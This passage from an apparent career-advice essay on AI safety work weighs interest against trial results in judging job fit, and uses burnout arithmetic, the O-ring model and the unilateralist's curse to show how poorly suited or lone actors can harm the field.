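People's beliefs about where passion comes from also seem to make little difference to how their jobs turn out. Patricia Chen and colleagues compared workers who thought passion comes from finding the right job with those who thought it grows over time. The World Economic Forum's *Why you don’t have to find the perfect job fit* (2015) reports that the first group felt better suited to their jobs at the start, but both groups were now about equally passionate, satisfied and successful, and earned similar incomes. In USC Dornsife's *Fulfillment at Work*, Chen explains that people who expect passion to grow are more willing to put other goals ahead of immediate enjoyment. In the same article, one of her co-authors warned that nobody yet knows how someone could develop a passion for work they despise or fear, and that people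 shouldn't apply the results before further testing.

Leila can therefore discount both boredom and excitement in her first week. Her feelings in the fourth week, once the software works and she knows roughly what she is doing, are better evidence. If she still dreads the job's central task then, she shouldn't count on coming to love it.

### Does research need more interest than other roles?

It's plausible that researchers depend more on their own curiosity than programme managers do. Researchers often choose their own direction and wait months to find out whether it was a good one. If they stop checking a strange result because it bores them, others may not notice. A programme manager with a workshop on Friday has a deadline and 30 attendees who will complain if lunch hasn't been arranged.

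Cerasoli and colleagues provide some support for this. They combined their results on intrinsic motivation with earlier figures on financial incentives to compare how much each contributed to performance. Intrinsic motivation had a weight of 0.35 for quality, while incentives had a weight of only 0.06. For quantity, incentives had the larger weight, at 0.33 compared with 0.24 for intrinsic motivation. Research depends mostly on quality, and an employer can't easily pay a bonus for each good idea.

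The difference between kinds of work is modest, though. Intrinsic motivation correlates at 0.35 with quality and 0.26 with quantity, so the more motivated of two people will be the better performer about 61% of the time on quality and 58% on quantity. Quality also matters in operations work, since hiring the wrong person is worse than hiring slowly.

Which part of research someone enjoys also matters. AI agents now write much of the code, so a person who loves programming but doesn't care which experiment to run next may find that the part of the job they enjoy is disappearing.

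### Working from duty

Someone who cares about AI safety might take a less enjoyable job because it needs doing, as some researchers did when they became managers out of a sense of duty.

People can also make dull work more bearable by changing how they do it. *Implicit Theories of Interest Regulation* draws on a theory that people who make a boring but valuable task more interesting in this way persist longer and are more likely to return to it. Dana might try to halve the time the monthly accounts take, or do them with a colleague. But according to the same theory, people need to feel interested at least some of the time to stay motivated, so duty may not be enough in a job with no enjoyable parts.

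The kind of duty probably matters too. Self-determination theory, the main psychological theory of intrinsic motivation, places motives on a scale from outside pressure to free choice. Someone who does the accounts because she believes in the organisation is closer to free choice than someone who does them to avoid feeling guilty.

The main danger is burnout, which is exhaustion from prolonged stress at work. People who work for a cause may be more at risk because turning down any task seems to have terrible consequences, although believing in the cause could also help them get through a bad month. None of the studies above measured burnout or looked at AI safety workers, so we can only guess how large this risk is. The closest figure comes from Van Iddekinge and colleagues, who found a correlation of -0.19 between interest and intending to quit. This means that in 56% of randomly chosen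 pairs of people, the more interested person is less inclined to leave.

Even a moderate difference in how long people stay can outweigh a difference in yearly output. Suppose Dana could do 8 units of good a year in a job she takes out of duty, with a 25% chance of burning out at the end of each year, or 6 units in a job she enjoys, with a 10% chance. If she does nothing useful after burning out, her expected totals are:

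| Years of work available | Job taken out of duty | Enjoyable job |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18.5 | 16.3 |
| 5 | 24.4 | 24.6 |
| 10 | 30.2 | 39.1 |

People who expect AI to make their work irrelevant within three years have more reason to take the job they would do out of duty, and people with longer to work have more reason to take the one they would enjoy. The chances of burning out are invented, and a correlation of -0.19 alone wouldn't justify such a large gap between them. A gap that large would need more specific evidence, such as the person having already left a similar job exhausted.

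### Counting interest once

Fit means how well someone will perform over time, so interest should be part of the estimate of fit. Leila shouldn't estimate her fit from her trial and then raise the estimate for enthusiasm, because her enthusiasm probably already helped her do well in the trial.

Interest and trial results can overlap a lot as evidence. Suppose trial results correlate with the logarithm of research output at 0.33, interest correlates with it at 0.32, and the two signals correlate with each other at 0.3. Leila is one standard deviation above average on both. If she adds the signals as if they were independent, she will expect her log output to be 0.65 standard deviations above average. Allowing for the overlap gives each signal a weight of about 0.25, which lowers the estimate to 0.50. In the lognormal example, she should then expect to produce 1.9 times as much as someone who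 is average on both signals, rather than 2.3 times.

Leaving interest out is also a mistake. *Interests as predictors of performance* (Nye, Butt and colleagues, 2018) describes it as an omitted and underappreciated variable. In Leila's case, the trial alone would predict only 1.5 times the average person's output.

Interest can also affect how many years she stays, which a yearly estimate of fit leaves out. She can account for this in the number of years she expects to work, as in Dana's table, unless she has already lowered her estimate of fit because she expects to burn out. Her own happiness is also a good reason to prefer a job, but she shouldn't count it as extra impact.

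How much weight Dana should give to interest depends on what else she knows. She has ten years of results as a project manager, and those results already reflect any effect of her interest on her work. She has no record as a researcher, so whether she enjoys a research trial should count for more.

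## When can a poorly suited person do harm?

Someone badly suited to a job usually just achieves little. In some AI safety roles, though, they could leave the field worse off than if nobody had done the job. Multiplying a role's importance by a person's fit doesn't account for this risk.

Someone who writes a novel that nobody will publish wastes some time at worst, as 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* points out. People can do more damage in a field where success is hard to measure, experts disagree, the public hasn't formed an opinion yet, and opponents can use one person's mistake to discredit everyone else. 80,000 Hours considers global health fairly safe by these standards and thinks AI policy and strategy may be the riskiest area it recommends.

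### Which roles carry the most risk?

In AI safety, the risk that a poorly suited person does harm depends on whether others can reverse their mistakes, how much authority they have, how closely anyone supervises them, and how much other work relies on theirs.

| Role | A serious mistake | How easily others can contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Junior research | Gets a wrong result | A mentor or reviewer often catches it, and others can publish a correction |
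| Policy advocacy | Misinforms a legislator's adviser, or pushes for a rule that backfires | The adviser may stop meeting anyone from the field, and laws are slow to change |
| Grantmaking | Funds a harmful project or rejects a very good one | Few other funders can step in |
| Security | Leaves one way into a system that stores a powerful model | Nobody can take back a stolen copy |
| Public communication | Gives a large audience a misleading first impression | Corrections reach fewer people |
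| Senior operations | Hires badly or mishandles the organisation's legal affairs | Everyone else's work may stop while colleagues sort it out |
| Leadership | Picks a bad strategy or expands too fast | Staff may not dare to object, and shrinking again means sacking people |

Suppose a skilled policy adviser does 10 units of good a year, with a 2% chance of a mistake that does the field 100 units of harm. The adviser's average is 10 − 2 = 8 units. Leila, straight out of university, would do 4 units of good in the same job and have a 10% chance of making the same mistake, so her average would be 4 − 10 = −6. In a junior research post, she would also do 4 units of good, but the worst mistake would do only 5 units of harm. With the same 10% chance of making it, her average would be 4 − 0.5 = 3.5.

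In nine years out of ten, Leila would do 4 units of good as a policy adviser and nothing would go wrong, so she and her employer probably wouldn't notice that she was doing harm on average.

Junior researchers can also do harm. They take up a mentor's time, and 80,000 Hours warns that a small field can get a poor reputation if weak papers dilute its best work. Someone who studies dangerous abilities in AI models could also publish a method that helps attackers, but most junior researchers have a supervisor who can stop them from publishing it.

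Grantmakers have far more authority. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the few dozen in the field give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Even $200 million split among 60 grantmakers would average more than $3 million each to give out. Many grantmakers are quite junior, and some critics worry that those who fund policy work have little experience of advocacy. One grantmaker replied that advocates get such weak and slow feedback that their experience teaches them less than people think. That would make grantmakers' inexperience less worrying, but it would also be a reason to worry more about experienced advocates.

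The number of funders affects which mistakes are likely. Well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety probably comes from Coefficient Giving, so a good project that it rejects may never start. With many independent funders, a good project would have more chances to get funded, but so would a harmful one, because only one funder would need to misjudge it.

### Damaging what other people rely on

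People can do harm even when their own work looks useful. 80,000 Hours imagines a first-year medical student who gives first aid to a badly injured pedestrian. A passer-by was about to call an ambulance but doesn't, because the student seems to have taken charge. Someone who gets a job ahead of a better candidate, or announces a project and never finishes it, can make things worse in the same way.

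Relationships are easier to damage than to repair. 80,000 Hours points out that if a newcomer visits every rich donor who might fund AI safety and can't answer obvious objections, those donors may refuse to meet the next person with a similar idea, who may be much better prepared.

80,000 Hours gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, an excellent researcher but a poor advocate for his own research. In 1847, he found that doctors could save patients by washing their hands, and infections on his unit fell sharply. After a series of miscommunications and political conflicts, his colleagues came to regard him as a crank, the hospital demoted him, and its doctors stopped washing their hands. 80,000 Hours thinks clearer communication and better relationships might have got the idea accepted decades earlier.

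First impressions also last. 80,000 Hours used to promote "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate. It wasn't sure that this was the best option, but the idea brought easy publicity. Many people still think earning to give is the organisation's top recommendation, even though 80,000 Hours has said several times that most people shouldn't do it. Similarly, Dalton and Vollmer say in a talk on avoiding accidental harm that the first person to speak publicly about safe AI can influence how everyone else discusses it, which does a lot of damage if somebody better would otherwise have spoken first.

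Newcomers can also release hazardous information because they don't know which facts are sensitive. Someone who learns that a technology could cause a catastrophe may want to warn the public to pressure politicians to act. The warning might work, but it could also give the idea to people who want to cause a catastrophe.

80,000 Hours also says it made leadership mistakes early on by hiring too quickly, promoting itself before it had a service that people clearly wanted, and trying to do too many things. It thinks most of these mistakes only slowed it down. This is one organisation's view of itself, but it suggests that inexperienced leaders often survive their mistakes.

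### A weak link in a strong team

Some teams lose most of their work if one member fails. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) takes its name from the seals that malfunctioned in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. Kremer defines a worker's skill, q, as the share of a product's full value that remains, on average, after that worker has done their task. Leaving out the part of the model that deals with capital, a team with n tasks produces

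output = full value × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Collins calculates in *Kremer’s O-ring theory of economic development* that ten people who each have a skill of 0.95 produce 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the full value. If someone with a skill of 0.5 replaces one of them, output falls by almost half, to 0.95⁹ × 0.5, or 32%.

The same hire does less damage in a weak team. If the other nine people had a skill of 0.8, replacing a tenth member at 0.95 with one at 0.5 would lose 6% of the full value, compared with 28% in the strong team. A strong organisation therefore has more reason to be picky. Kremer notes that a worker whose skill doesn't match the team's might even be worth a negative wage. Adding another mediocre worker doesn't help under the model's assumption that two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one.

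When people work in sequence, a mistake at the end ruins more work than one at the start, so in Kremer's model the most skilled workers come last. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he added the face and hands. In AI safety, a junior researcher who sets up an experiment badly may waste a week, but someone who misreports the finished results to a government could waste a year's work by the whole team.

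Not all AI safety work fits this model. If ten researchers run separate projects and one fails, the other nine keep their value. The model fits operations better, because researchers can't work without pay, contracts and computers, and security, because a thief needs only one way in. It assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. If a colleague caught half of the weak member's errors, the weak member's effective skill would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, and the team would produce 47% of the full value instead of 32%.

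Kremer's basic model can't describe the worst cases, though, such as someone leaking a dangerous method. A leak can leave the world worse off than if the team had never existed, whereas the most a bad worker can do in the model is destroy everything that colleagues have made.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even a group of careful people can do harm if any one of them can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think that publishing the discovery is too risky, but the most optimistic member disagrees and mentions it at a conference, which decides the matter for everyone.

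If N people each have a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If ten people each have a 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs and the group does the harmful thing is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. To bring the group's risk down to 10%, each person's chance of error would have to be about 1%.

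A single person with poor judgement can account for most of the risk. If ten people each have an independent 2% chance of taking a harmful action by mistake, the chance that at least one of them does is 18%. If someone with a 30% chance replaces one of them, the total rises to 42%. The other nine can't bring it back to 18% by being more careful, unless they can stop the tenth from acting.

The 65% figure is too high if people make the same mistakes, for example because they have all read the same blog posts. If their errors were identical, the chance of a harmful act would be 10%.

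Nobody in this model is selfish, and people are as likely to underestimate an act's value as to overestimate it. The curse also applies when any one person can block something good. If ten organisations must all sign a useful agreement and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them blocks it.

### What the remedies cost

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people first share their information and reasons. This takes time, and people may not know who else is in a position to act. They may still disagree. If the question is whether to reveal a secret, discussing it widely could reveal the secret.

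People can also be more cautious without talking to anyone, by asking what they should believe if everyone else thinks the act is a bad idea. In one version of the model, the true values of projects and the errors in people's estimates both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, they should go ahead when their estimate is above 0. That threshold rises to 0.54 if two people can each act, and to 1 if four can.

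With four people, this rule cuts the chance that someone starts a project with a true value of −1 from 50% to 9%. But it also cuts the chance that someone starts a mildly good project, with a true value of 0.5, from 99% to 77%. The rule also requires people to know roughly how many others could act and how accurate their own estimates are, which they rarely know.

The third remedy is to let the group decide, even if some members still disagree. Almost any procedure helps. If only the tallest of the ten people may act, the chance of a harmful act falls from 65% to 10%. If they take a majority vote, it falls to about 1 in 7,000, assuming their errors are independent. Requiring all ten to agree would be even safer, but it would block good projects as often as in the example of the ten organisations.

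Scientists have sometimes managed this without a formal vote. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines. Such agreements are harder to reach when people can't identify everyone who might act, or don't trust the people making the decision. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether a vote should include the people the act will affect.

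They admit that history offers some evidence against conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably opposed leaking them. A LessWrong post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, and that anyone who wants to stop a project should point to a specific harm. The post praises Semmelweis, whom 80,000 Hours uses as a warning. Both can be right, since he should have acted on his discovery and should also have been better at persuading people. A reader of the post suggests thinking independently but relying on many people's views when choosing important actions.

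Existing institutions often limit the problem. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a drug researcher who finds a promising molecule that may have side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated areas and new technologies, and that future AI falls into all three. Some AI laws have taken effect since then, but there is no equivalent of drug trials for a public campaign or a private meeting with a politician.

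### Do these warnings deter the wrong people?

80,000 Hours expects cautious people, who need its advice least, to be the most likely to follow it. Suppose 100 people want to work in policy. Of these, 80 are careful, with a 2% chance of making a serious mistake, and 20 are reckless, with a 20% chance. The expected number of serious mistakes is 5.6. If a warning puts off half of the careful people and none of the reckless ones, that number falls to 4.8. The warning prevents an expected 0.8 mistakes, but the field loses 40 careful people and the average risk per remaining person rises from 5.6% to 8%.

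Leaving a post empty also does harm. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that an organisation without a good head of operations may be unable to hire several more researchers. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that American AI safety has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. The second estimate comes from an argument for more advocacy, but if it is even roughly right, the field may be losing more by having too few of these conversations than by having some go badly.

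It is hard to judge in advance whether a newcomer will do harm. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* describes how Orpheus, who worked at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, held 50 to 70 meetings in Washington in May and June 2023 with very little policy experience. Before going, Orpheus consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance. Several were in favour, most were unsure, and one prominent person said not to go.

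The meetings seemed to go well. Staffers were grateful for basic explanations of AI, and some introduced Orpheus to colleagues or sent draft proposals. But staffers are polite to everyone, so a visitor who had made a bad impression might never find out. Orpheus thinks it is reasonable to fear that incompetent newcomers will weaken existing work. But Orpheus also found the policy community too dismissive of new efforts, and believes this slowed them down considerably.

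Orpheus took steps to reduce the risk, including practising with familiar policymakers, asking for blunt feedback, and getting the employer's approval. Orpheus planned to hold a few meetings first and arrange more only if they went well.

### Starting small, under supervision

A good supervisor can make a risky job suitable for a beginner. If an experienced colleague caught three-quarters of Leila's serious mistakes before they did damage, her yearly risk would fall from 10% to 2.5%, and her average impact would rise from −6 to 1.5 units of good a year. But if the colleague does 20 units of good a year and spent a tenth of their time supervising her, they would do 2 units less, which is more than the 1.5 she would add. Hiring her would then be worthwhile only if she improved in later years.

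80,000 Hours generally recommends working in an area for at least one to three years before leading an independent or high-stakes project, and longer in very technical areas. Beginners can do useful work under supervision during this time. 80,000 Hours makes exceptions for emergencies. For example, it doesn't think everyone without relevant experience should have stayed out of the response to COVID-19.

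Employers can hand over responsibility in stages. Leila could begin by drafting memos for a colleague to check and send, then lead meetings with the colleague present, and only later lead them alone. Dana could start as head of operations with a spending limit and a second person to sign large contracts. A new grantmaker could recommend grants for a year before approving any. In security, a colleague can review each change before it takes effect. Communicators can test a message on a small audience before a campaign reaches millions.

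Leaders are harder to supervise, and 80,000 Hours notes that the more they succeed, the less willing people are to challenge them. It recommends a board and strong co-founders who can check the most important decisions. These safeguards work only if the board members and co-founders are willing to say no and know enough to see when they should.

People who consult others about a risky project should ask whether it would do harm, not only whether others like it. 80,000 Hours advises dropping a project if, after discussion, a significant minority of informed people still think it would do significant harm. One objector among the 10 to 20 people Orpheus consulted probably isn't a significant minority. If someone merely finds a project unexciting, that is little reason to stop, but there is good reason to wait if they can explain how it would damage work already under way.
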